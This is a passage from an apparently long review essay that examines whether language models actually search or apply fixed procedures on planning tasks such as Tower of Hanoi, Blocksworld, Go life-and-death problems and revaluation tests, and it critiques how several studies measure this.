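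Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This supports the view that the models knew the method, but does not show that they could follow it for hundreds of moves. The program is the same for 3 disks as for 15, so writing it tests recall more than planning.

A small chance of error on each move explains much of the collapse. If a model gets 99% of moves right, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a solution of $d$ moves is $0.99^d$. That gives 73% for 5 disks, 8% for 8 disks and almost nothing for 10. The first mistake would typically come within about the first hundred moves, however many disks there were. This is close to what happened with 10 disks, but a constant error rate does not explain why Claude's first mistake came earlier with 12 disks (before move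 50) than with 10 (after move 100).

The criticism of River Crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on unsolvable cases. They removed those cases in their revised paper and pointed out that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, where a solution exists, so the main result for this puzzle still holds.

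Lawsen is also right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, but his comparison has faults. He gives the Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1, which is true only for someone who already knows the rule, since the player usually has three legal moves. He gives Blocks World a branching factor that grows with the square of the number of blocks, but Apple's version has only three places to put blocks, so there are never more than six moves. He adds that the prompt asked for the shortest plan, which is much harder to find than just any valid plan. In the revised Apple paper, that prompt does not include the word "minimum".

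### The retest

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. In ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output length was not the main cause of failure.

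Asking for a few moves at a time makes the method harder to apply in one respect, because the simple rule alternates between the smallest disk and the others, and someone who sees only the current position has to work out which comes next. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also let two copies of the model take turns while sharing a memory of earlier moves. This worked worse, and the copies had trouble from four disks onwards. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth between positions without finishing, which even a crude search avoids if it keeps a record of the positions it has visited.

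Gemini did much better at River Crossing once all the puzzles had solutions. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where it also used the most tokens. It had little trouble with two-person boats, so it did not share the early failures of the models in Apple's study.

The 100-pair puzzle is easy because it has a general policy, in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time. Every actor stays beside their own agent, so no crossing can break the rule, and the whole plan takes 197 crossings. With five pairs and three seats, two pairs no longer fit in the boat, and the player has to find one of a few workable sequences. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to the narrow regions where conventional search algorithms also struggle. Gemini's difficulty therefore depended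 on how much search the puzzle required, not how long its solution was. Gemini wrote longer traces on the harder puzzle, as one would expect if it was searching in them, but its low success rate suggests that it searched poorly or that much of the text was not search.

### When a longer context gets in the way

A model can also fail on longer solutions because of how it uses its earlier text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with small six-layer transformers that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and keep only the last digit of each result. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model computes 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7.

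One model learned from complete traces, with every intermediate step in context. The other was recursive, solving each subproblem in a fresh context and passing back only the answer. Both learned from the same calculations, with traces of up to 595 tokens, and both were almost perfect on new expressions with traces within that length. The table shows their accuracy on expressions with longer traces.

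| Trace length, as a multiple of the training limit | Complete trace | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The steps were no harder in the longer traces. Another experiment suggests why the model with complete traces failed. Yang, Li and colleagues built training examples in which an intermediate value always equalled the final answer, then broke this link in the test. The model with complete traces scored 100% when the link held and 7.0% when it was broken, giving the misleading value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see that value, scored 87.3% with the link broken.

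The failing model had probably never learned the rule in a form that worked regardless of context, so it did not simply misapply a known rule. But the same kind of network learned the steps well enough to reuse them when irrelevant text was hidden, and the paper proves that a transformer reading the complete trace could represent the same rule. A sudden failure on longer traces is therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond a model's reasoning. Irrelevant text may also explain some of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, but not all of it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed when it started afresh every few moves.

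### Plans of several hundred steps

*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply to the Apple paper, warned against reading too much into its results, because larger models had since overcome many of the failures reported in earlier papers of this kind. Newer models can handle much longer plans. In the renaming experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, some produced valid plans of more than 1,000 steps.

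In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) examined whether such plans are also as short as possible. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of Blocksworld, one solved example and a new problem, with the facts in scrambled order. In most of their problems, the blocks mentioned in the goal (goal blocks) start in separate towers, and the model has to stack them into one new tower.

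Under these conditions, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. If $T$ is the set of goal blocks and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, it is

$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1).$$

Each block in the way takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each goal block except the lowest then takes two more. In one of the smaller problems, the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks sit on b3 and three on b16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

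The problems grow in four ways. High Towers has a single block to retrieve and 12 towers, whose heights rise from 8 to nearly 1,000. Harvest keeps the towers short but increases their number, with one goal block in each. Interleaved Harvest puts two goal blocks in each tower. The Grand Challenge increases the height and number of towers and the number of goal blocks together.

They also rewrote most of the problems as graphs. The table became a root node, the hand became a transfer node, and the towers became chains of nodes that the model had to detach and reattach. This hides the blocks more thoroughly than new names do, but the legal sequences of moves stay the same. The results from their appendix are shown below, with the number of optimal plans in brackets.

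| Problem set | Problems | Valid plans, Blocksworld | Valid plans, graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 (13) | 14 (14) |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 (9) | 13 (5) |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 (5) | Not reported |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 (16) | 14 (14) |

In High Towers, Gemini found optimal plans of up to 619 steps for blocks and 989 for graphs. It also solved a Harvest problem with 104 goal blocks in 766 steps and an Interleaved Harvest problem with 144 goal blocks in 788, both the minimum possible. Those two plans are its only optimal Blocksworld plans with more than 100 goal blocks, so they show that it can solve problems of that size optimally, but not that it usually does.

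Bohnet and colleagues say that Gemini tracks the optimal length "with near-perfect precision". That is true of its valid plans in High Towers and the Grand Challenge. In High Towers, though, any plan that moves only the blocks in the way is optimal. In Harvest, 5 of its 14 valid plans were too long, including one of 456 steps where 268 would have been enough. Across all four sets, Gemini solved 61 of 174 Blocksworld problems and found the shortest plan for 43.

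The success rates in the main text also differ from those in the appendix. The main text gives a rate of about 58% for both versions of Harvest, with optimal plans falling from 21% in the standard version to 10% in the interleaved one. The appendix has the same figures for optimal plans, but its success rates are 33% and 36%. By the appendix's figures, success still holds steady when the towers contain two goal blocks, but the share of valid plans that are optimal falls from 64% to 28%.

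Gemini also outperformed both LAMA, which did badly on Spanner, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans. However, each planner had only 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. A short program that applied the clearing rule would have solved all the standard problems immediately, so beating these planners is not evidence of better search.

### What a constant cost per step means

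Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan in its successful attempts, and this ratio was similar in every problem set. Failed attempts tended to use more tokens, whereas the reasoning traces in Apple's study shrank. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model "effectively executes a search algorithm within its own context window".

They use "search" to mean looking up facts, not comparing possible actions by their results. Gemini has to look through scrambled facts to learn that b34 sits on b3, that b26 sits on b34, and so on up the tower. The summaries of its traces describe this kind of lookup, followed by a list of blocks to remove. Each block has at most one block directly on top of it, so there are no alternatives to compare.

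The constant number of tokens per step also fits a general policy better. With $W$ towers, a player can move any of the $W$ top blocks to another tower or the table, which gives about $W^2$ moves. That is 144 moves for the 12 towers in High Towers and more than 10,000 for the 104-tower Harvest problem. If Gemini had compared even a modest share of these moves in its trace, its tokens per step should have risen sharply in problems with more towers.

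The wasted steps also suggest a fixed procedure. The appendix lists nine valid graph plans for Harvest that are longer than necessary, and seven are exactly two steps too long, whether the shortest plan has 36 steps or 766. A procedure that always includes one unnecessary move would produce the same excess at every size, whereas a process that compared plans by length should have removed the extra move at least in the small problems.

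In Interleaved Harvest, Gemini's valid plans were either optimal or at least 20% longer than the shortest plan. The shortest plan sometimes moves a goal block straight onto the new tower, while a simpler method puts it on the table first and wastes two actions. Most of the longer plans wasted between 2.5 and 4 actions per tower, about as many as this detour would add for one or two blocks. Gemini seems to have used a single method throughout each problem. Bohnet and colleagues likewise suggest that it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing towers.

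Many of the failures look like mistakes in carrying out the right method. In the graph version of the Grand Challenge, 12 of the 19 invalid plans had exactly as many steps as the shortest valid plan. In the Blocksworld version, though, Gemini solved all 15 of the shortest problems, which needed up to 422 steps, but only one of the other 18. A small, constant chance of error per step would have made success decline more gradually, so the model probably also reached some limit on how much it could track or write.

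None of this rules out search entirely. Gemini may have compared several methods before choosing one, especially in the graph version, and a brief comparison at the start would hardly change the number of tokens per step. It could also look a few moves ahead within a forward pass, which would not show up in a token count. Bohnet and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot rule out "just repetitive pattern application". For the long plans, a general policy is the simpler explanation, because each problem has a clear next step and Gemini's effort hardly depends on how many other moves it could make.

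## Problems that require comparing alternatives

A solver needs search when several next steps look reasonable and no known rule picks the right one, which was not the case in Gemini's Blocksworld problems. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) measures this with lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search (checking all positions one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on) needed to determine which step to take. A chain of any length has a lookahead of 1, but if a path forks and both branches look equally good for ten steps, the lookahead is about ten.

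Life-and-death problems in the board game Go require comparing alternatives. A group of stones dies if the opponent can fill every empty point next to it, and it is safe if it can enclose two separate spaces, called eyes. The solver has to find a first move that saves or kills the group however the opponent replies. A solver that searches would consider a few first moves, look for the strongest reply to each, drop any move that a reply refutes, and spend its remaining effort on the others. A solver that follows a heuristic such as "play in the middle of the eye space" picks a move immediately and is often right, but it doesn't check any replies.

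### A model of incomplete exploration

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) argues that language models explore such problems incompletely. It models the problem as a tree in which each path involves $d$ choices between two branches, and $m$ of the $2^d$ endpoints are solutions. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then backs up to the most recent untried branch. With enough time, it always finds a solution. A "wandering" solver works the same way but sometimes overlooks a branch and everything beyond it.

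Let $q$ be the chance that the solver keeps the branch it needs at any one decision. To reach a particular solution, it must keep the right branch all the way down, which has probability $q^{d-1}$. (The exponent should arguably be $d$, since the problem has $d$ decisions, but this changes little.) It therefore misses that solution with probability $1-q^{d-1}$. If the misses are independent, it misses all $m$ solutions with probability $(1-q^{d-1})^m$, so its chance of success is

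$$p = 1-\left(1-q^{d-1}\right)^m.$$

The table gives the results for a solver that keeps the right branch 95% of the time.

| Depth | One solution | Five solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 63% | 99% |
| 20 | 38% | 91% |
| 50 | 8% | 34% |

When a problem has five solutions, the solver looks almost perfect up to depth 10. Lu and colleagues warn that a test of only shallow problems with many solutions would hide its weakness.

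Assuming independence overstates the solver's success rate, because solutions in a tree share part of their path. Suppose that all five solutions at depth 20 share their first 15 decisions. The solver then succeeds at most $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, of the time, compared with 91% under independence. The formula also assumes that the chance of overlooking a branch is constant, although a model may well lose track more often as its trace gets longer.

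Lu and colleagues also assume that time is nearly unlimited. They allow more than $d \cdot 2^d$ steps, which is 160 at depth 5 but about 21 million at depth 20. No reasoning trace is that long. At depth 20, even a solver that never overlooked a branch would usually reach its length limit before finding a solution, unless it had good heuristics for choosing where to search first.

The solver in this model searches by trying alternatives, backtracking from dead ends and recognising a solution when it reaches one, but its success rate still decays exponentially with depth. When there is only one solution, a model that follows a fixed policy and makes an error on 5% of its steps would produce the same curve. We therefore can't tell from a steep decline whether a model searches unreliably or does not search at all.

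Adding solutions while keeping the depth fixed would be more informative. At depth 20, going from one solution to five should raise the searcher's success rate from 38% to as much as 91%. A model that commits to a single line and makes a mistake would gain almost nothing from the extra solutions, because it reaches only one of about a million endpoints.

### How written exploration goes wrong

Lu and colleagues also sorted the errors they found in reasoning traces. They gave models eight tasks and required them to write each step in a fixed notation, so that a program could compare the trace with a correct one. They describe eight types of failure:

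| Failure | What happens in the trace |
|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The model examines something the problem does not allow, such as using one number twice |
| Procedure omission | It stops early or skips part of the possibilities |
| Incorrect backtracking | It goes back to the wrong earlier point, or restores that point wrongly |
| State revisitation | It retries something it has already examined |
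| Infinite self-loop | It repeats the same steps without end |
| State staleness | It reasons from a situation that an earlier step has changed |
| Execution error | It makes a mistake in arithmetic or in looking something up |
| Unfaithful conclusion | Its answer does not match its own reasoning |

The 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, shows two of these failures. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 three times, getting 19 each time, before finding the correct answer, 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model cycled through the same two attempts 90 times and used up its token allowance.

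Not all of these failures are evidence against search. Revisiting old attempts and backtracking to the wrong place are errors we would expect from a searcher with a poor memory, since a heuristic that gives one answer has no earlier attempts to return to. Stale states and arithmetic mistakes would make a general policy fail just as easily. Lu and colleagues also saw models abandon a promising line halfway, which would be a failure to direct effort well, but they did not find a reliable way to measure it.

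Their definition of systematic exploration is stricter than the one of search used here. Each state in the trace must be directly reachable from the one before, the trace must reach a goal, and every state must help find a goal or rule something out. Read literally, this excludes A*, because A* jumps between partial plans according to their scores. It also excludes an orderly search that runs out of time. A model they describe as "wandering" may therefore still be searching in the sense used here.

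To measure how common the failures are, Lu and colleagues asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. For example, 1, 1, 2 has three orderings. Every model found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. But this task doesn't require comparing alternatives, because a model can produce the whole list by always writing the next ordering in numerical order. The decline may therefore have the same cause as the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, where models lost their place in a long procedure.

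Lu and colleagues leave open whether systematic search can emerge from training or whether developers must build it in. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) explains theoretically how transformers can implement and learn depth-first search on directed graphs. The architecture therefore does not seem to be the obstacle, but the proof does not show whether a particular language model has learned to search.

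### Life and death in Go

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 Go problems, 200 at each of three difficulty levels. The correct line of play averages 2.8 moves on the easy problems and 11.9 on the hard ones. In one version, the model chooses from four first moves. The wrong options are plausible moves near the right one, many of them suggested by Go programs. In the open version, the model must produce the first move itself.

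Two Go programs provide reference points. One uses Monte Carlo tree search without learned guidance. It tries out continuations and gradually tries more of those that begin with moves that have done well. The other, KataGo, is a very strong program that combines tree search with a neural network trained on Go. Each could run up to 200 trials per problem. The table shows how often each system found a correct first move.

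| System | Easy, four options | Easy, open | Hard, four options | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 17% | 34% | 5% |
| Unguided tree search | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

Random guessing among the four options would score about 27% rather than 25%, because some problems accept more than one of the listed moves. All three language models are therefore only slightly above chance on the hard problems. With 200 problems, the standard error for guessing is about 3 points, so 33% is near the upper limit of what guessing would plausibly produce. Gemini's 19% in the open version is more impressive, because there are dozens of legal moves to guess from.

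Bai and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each reasoning trace into a tree of the moves it considers. Two human experts checked 300 of these trees and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the feature. From each tree, the team calculated a search-efficiency score:

$$E = 100\,[\,0.5(1-W) + 0.3F + 0.2(1-R)\,].$$

$W$ is the share of the tree under wrong first moves. $F$ is 1 if the model examined the correct move first and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the correct move's place in the order the model examined moves, from 0 if it came first to 1 if it never appeared. Bai and colleagues conclude that language models lie between blind and guided search.

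### Do the models lie between blind and guided search?

The efficiency score fails a basic check. A solver that goes through the four options in the order listed, gives each the same attention, and always picks the right one would be doing excellent search. But three quarters of its effort would go to wrong moves, it would start with the right move a quarter of the time, and $R$ would average 0.375, so its score would be 12.5 + 7.5 + 12.5 = 32.5.

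Eight of the nine models in the main comparison scored between 30.1 and 34.3 on the medium and hard problems with four options. The prompt included an instruction to consider the continuations after each option, so the models probably just worked through the listed options. Scores on this version are therefore very weak evidence of how well the models searched.

The score is also unreliable in the open version. On the hard problems, unguided tree search scored 13.4, higher than every language model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it found the fewest correct moves. About 12 of those points came from the last term of the formula, which rewards a program for considering the correct move even if it then chooses a different one. A program that considers every legal move always earns points this way.

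For the open problems, a high score mostly requires thinking of the right move early. A strong Go player does this by recognising shapes before reading out any replies. KataGo's results show how much this knowledge contributes. With four options, the move it ranked first at the start of its search was correct on 97% of easy problems, 62% of medium ones and 48% of hard ones. After the full search, its accuracy was 97%, 75% and 58%, so search added nothing on the easy problems and 10 to 13 points on the others. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) studied the program on endgame puzzles with and without search, and the same comparison would be useful here.

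Bai and colleagues defend their score by pointing to its strong correlation with accuracy (about 0.91). But a model that knows the right move tends to mention it early and answer correctly, so knowledge alone could produce the correlation. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more promising approach with 21 logic puzzles. It compares the reasoning in a trace with the smallest set of claims needed for the solution. This measure distinguishes focused from diffuse reasoning even when models have similar accuracy and token counts.

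The two reference programs are also poor endpoints for a scale of search ability. On hard open problems, the unguided search had up to 65 moves to choose from in a single position, so 200 trials gave it about three per move. A random choice among 65 moves would be right about 1.5% of the time, and the program was right 1% of the time. Better search can do far more with little knowledge of Go. *Search versus Knowledge for Solving Life and Death Problems in Go* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2005) describes a search engine that, on problems with enclosed boundaries, outperformed GoTools, which relied much more on expert knowledge.

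KataGo has a different handicap because it chooses moves to win the whole game, not to solve the local problem. According to the forum post *Asking KataGo to solve tsumego* (2022), it often chooses an empty corner over the local problem when the rest of the board is bare. This may explain why its accuracy on easy problems falls from 97% to 49% without the list of options. Gemini scores 65% on those problems without the list. That is higher than KataGo, which was supposed to be the upper endpoint, but it is little evidence that Gemini searches better.

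In the same traces, Kimi-K2.5 examined the correct move first in 32% of the easy problems with four options, but answered 57% correctly when it received the position as coordinates. Its final choice was correct much more often than the first move it examined. This is consistent with Kimi actually comparing the moves, although it might also have recognised the right move and then gone through the others because the prompt asked it to.

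The trees' depth is a worse sign for search. DeepSeek-R1's trees with four options had an average maximum depth of 4.6 at all three levels. That count includes a final verdict such as "Black lives", so on average it read fewer than four moves ahead, even on hard problems that took an average of 11.9 moves to solve. Its traces did not get longer either. A system that searches should read further when the position is still unsettled and it has room to continue.

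Kimi may have run out of tokens on the open problems. Its traces on the hard ones averaged 31,800 tokens, close to its output limit of about 32,000. In these traces it considered an average of 7.6 first moves, compared with 6.4 on the easy problems. Some of its failures could therefore have occurred because it had too many options to explore within the limit. Testing it with a higher limit would show whether this was the case.

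It is harder to rule out that the models had seen the positions before, because some of the problems come from classical collections. To test for this, Bai and colleagues rotated, mirrored or recoloured ten problems per model and asked for an answer without written reasoning. After a rotation by 180 degrees, the models chose the equivalent move only 60% of the time. A search based on the rules would not depend on the board's orientation. But because the models could not write out their reasoning, the test is better evidence of how they guess immediately than of any search in their traces.

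Gemini's result is the hardest to interpret because Google provides only summaries of its reasoning. These average about 700 tokens on the hard problems and mention about two first moves in the open version. Gemini may have learned enough Go to consider only two moves, or it may have examined ten, with eight left out of the summary. The efficiency score would be high in either case, so it can't distinguish knowledge of Go from omissions in the summary.

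### Does the written comparison decide the move?

Even a complete trace may not show how the model made its choice. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), using four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Players can put a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is much less common online than chess or Go, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves.

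The team ran a tournament between 27 models and extracted search trees from 9,696 traces, which came from the 14 models whose full traces were available. Models with larger trees tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, also won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Since the network was the same at both settings, the extra reasoning must have helped.

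Considering more first moves seems to have helped. Looking further ahead did not predict a higher win rate once the analysis accounted for the number of first moves considered. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, while earlier research put human players at 4 to 6, with experts looking further ahead. The human figures are estimates from a model of their play, so the comparison is rough.

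Chen, Li and colleagues then tried to predict each choice from the tree. A full-tree method scored the positions at the ends of all the branches and worked backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. A short-sighted method scored only the position right after each candidate move. The short-sighted method was more accurate for every model tested. On turns where only one of the two methods was right, the short-sighted method was right 1,236 times and the full-tree method 512 times. Earlier work had found the opposite for humans.

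The short-sighted method takes some account of the future, because its scoring counts unblocked rows of three, which threaten to win on the next move. A player who notices such patterns can allow for the opponent's reply without simulating it. The result therefore suggests that models rely on heuristics for later consequences, and that the long variations in their traces contribute little.

An experiment on three of the models supports this. The team deleted parts of a trace and had the model choose again. Removing the final statement of the decision and all the text about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Removing the longest discussion of a rejected move instead changed it in at most 1.2%. When the team put back only the text about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the choice differed from the original in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper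 analysis lowered this rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

The experiment shows that the written text matters, which most studies of reasoning traces cannot show, but it does not establish that the models compare their options. A model that picks the move its trace discusses most favourably would respond in the same way, because deleting a rejected move does not change which move that is. The restored text might also include verdicts that the model reached through the deeper analysis, which would make that analysis look less important than it was. A better test of comparison would change the verdict on the chosen move and leave the rest of the trace alone.

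In 40% to 68% of turns, the models made the same choice even without the text about it. They may have worked out the move again from the board, or their activations may have favoured it all along. Some systems do revise their answers internally. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model that reasons without writing settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases.

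Comparing moves only one step ahead counts as search under the definition used here, and the four-in-a-row traces fit that description reasonably well. They give little evidence of deeper search, and the scoring of positions could depend entirely on patterns specific to the game. A general-purpose search process would have to work even when those patterns no longer indicate who is winning.

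## Unfamiliar rules and new goals

Changing one rule can make familiar patterns useless without making a problem much harder. In the four-block puzzle, where blue sits on orange and the goal is orange on blue, suppose blue may no longer touch the table. A search program needs only the new rule as input. Two of the three shortest plans still work, because blue can still go onto red or yellow. The fixed procedure of putting every block on the table and then building breaks the rule with its second action. Someone would have to write a new procedure, or further training would have to produce one.

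Changing only the goal reveals less here, because the fixed procedure works for any arrangement of towers.

A new subject, such as planning for a model trained on mathematics, changes the vocabulary, the facts needed and the difficulty at once, so success or failure could have many causes. When testers change a single rule, the original problem serves as a control. The old answer also becomes a specific wrong answer, which helps them tell a model that kept to its old plan from one that made a mistake while working out a new one.

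### How revaluation tests work

Psychologists use revaluation tests to find out whether people recompute their choices or rely on stored ones. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) starts from two standard accounts of choice. A model-based learner works out the value of each action from scratch, using what it knows about where actions lead. A model-free learner stores values in advance, which is more efficient but less flexible.

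*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design in which participants first see two three-item sequences, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with one thing changed. Finally, they choose between the two starting items, which they have not seen since the change.

The six items can be pictured as six rooms. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $50. After walking both routes, a learner should prefer room 2. The experimenter then puts the learner in room 3, whose door now leads to room 6, and then in room 4, whose door now leads to room 5. Back at the start, the learner should choose room 1, because that route now ends at the $50.

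A model-free learner gets this wrong. It has stored a value of 10 for room 1 and 50 for room 2, and its new experience changes only the values of the later rooms, so it will keep choosing room 2 until it has walked the routes again. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that model-free methods have to relearn their policy when the dynamics of an environment change.

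Suppose instead that the doors stay the same and the experimenter swaps the money, so that room 5 holds $50 and room 6 holds $10. The right choice is again room 1, but now there is a way to find it without working through the route. The learner can store which rooms it expects to visit after each starting room, and keep the rewards in a separate list. Researchers call this stored forecast a successor representation. If $T$ holds the probabilities of moving from one room to another and $r$ the reward in each room, the values are

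$$V = r + \gamma Tr + \gamma^2T^2r + \cdots = Mr, \qquad M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2T^2 + \cdots,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. As *Reward Bases* points out, a learner that has stored $M$ can recompute every value immediately when only $r$ changes. With no discount, the row of $M$ for room 1 has a 1 for rooms 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the others. The value of room 1 is therefore whatever room 5 holds, and it rises from 10 to 50 as soon as the learner sees the new money.

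When the doors change, the same row is out of date. It still predicts room 5 after room 1, so the learner still chooses room 2.

| Learner | What it has stored | Choice after the money moves | Choice after the doors move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Room 1 is worth 10, room 2 is worth 50 | Room 2 (wrong) | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Room 1 ends in room 5, room 2 ends in room 6 | Room 1 (right) | Room 2 (wrong) |
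| Model-based | Where each door leads and what each room holds | Room 1 (right) | Room 1 (right) |

Like the fixed procedure for blocks, the successor learner can handle new goals as long as the rules stay the same. It also compares two options by their predicted results, but the predictions come from memory. General-purpose search has to accept a new description of the domain as well as a new goal, so only the change of doors tests it fully.

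The choice should come immediately after the change. Otherwise, a model-free learner could pass the new values back from room 3 to room 1 by replaying its old experiences, and then choose correctly without planning at the moment of choice.

*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes the 2017 experiments, in which people also had difficulty when the transitions changed. People can plan, so a wrong choice suggests only that the person relied on stored predictions that time.

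### CogEval

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) turned revaluation and related experiments into text. They tested GPT-4 and several other models on six maps, described as rooms, social ties or objects. In the smallest version, they described moving through the six rooms above, asked the model for the best first room, then described a change and asked again.

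GPT-4 averaged 0.67 out of 1 after changes in reward and 0.60 after changes in transitions. It scored 0.58 at finding the most rewarding path before any change, so the changes did not visibly hurt its performance. The models also did not share the successor learner's weakness. Six of the nine in the results table did better after changes in reward, but GPT-3.5, davinci-003 and Claude did better after changes in transitions.

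These results don't show that the models recomputed their plans in the way the human test is meant to detect. In the human experiment, participants build up a preference through experience, and the test measures whether they can override it. GPT-4 read about the original doors only a few lines before the new ones, so it had no habit to override. Momennejad and colleagues also point out that with small maps, the prompt already describes every path, and the model only has to change one step.

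Another weakness of the printed examples is that the correct answer changes from room 2 to room 1 in both the reward version and the transition version, so a model that switched its answer whenever the prompt mentioned a change would get both right. A stricter test would include changes that don't affect the correct answer, such as raising the $10 to $20. With only two rooms to choose from, random guessing would also be right half the time.

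GPT-4's results on harder tasks are more informative. When a new reward required a new policy, GPT-4 scored only 0.21. On a map with dense clusters of rooms, it had to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away. It failed in all 30 attempts at the least random setting and succeeded in at most 10% at the others. The models could list which rooms were connected, but they invented doors, took long routes or went round in loops. This suggests that they had the facts but could not reliably combine them into a path.

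Telling the models to use breadth-first or depth-first search helped on some of these maps, but not consistently. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on one kind of shortcut problem from 0.56 to 1.00, but on another kind its score went from 0.54 to 0.50. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

A system that uses search can still fail a revaluation test. According to Momennejad and colleagues, earlier work found that MuZero, a game-playing program with built-in tree search, failed to plan flexibly after local changes in reward. A search that relies on outdated predictions can examine many sequences of actions and still choose a bad one.

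To make the test work for a language model, researchers would first have to train it to give a habitual answer that it could then override. They could train a model on a set of invented mazes until it named the best first room immediately, and then state in the prompt that one door had moved. If the model changed its answer when, and only when, the move changed the best first room, it would be recomputing outcomes. If it could do this only when allowed to write out its reasoning, the recomputation would be happening in that written reasoning.

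More recent work suggests that language models store relationships in a form that would suit such a test. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 openly available models two facts at a time, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relationships that follow from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The models mostly stored each stated link separately and combined links when a question required it.

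This matters for revaluation because a model that stores "room 1 leads to room 3" and "room 3 leads to room 5" separately can replace the second link and immediately get the right answer, while a model that stores only "room 1 ends in room 5" cannot. But Qin and colleagues asked the models about facts with one correct answer and did not have them choose between actions, so their experiments show a component that search could use but do not show search itself.

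### Rules that contradict experience

A model that has practised one version of a task in training has a habit it must override when the rules change. Counterfactual tests use this by changing a usually unstated assumption. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes a task as a function $f_w$ that turns an input into an output under a "world model" $w$, the background conditions. A counterfactual test changes $w$ but keeps the function and the input the same.

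Addition in an unfamiliar base is a simple case. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8, 7 + 2 makes exactly nine, so the last digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so the answer is 100. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10, while one that answers 90 has carried correctly in the first column but gone back to base 10 in the second.

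*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) is the best-known experiment of this kind. It tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The models did substantially worse under the changed conditions, whether or not the prompt asked them to reason step by step, though they usually did better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check of whether it understood the new condition, so misunderstanding does not explain most of its losses. The paper interprets the results as evidence that the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer easily.

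That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2023, but the gap is better evidence about practice than about search. Adding in base 9 requires a modified procedure but no comparison of alternatives. A model could therefore pass without searching, and a model that searches could fail because it didn't apply the new carrying rule consistently.

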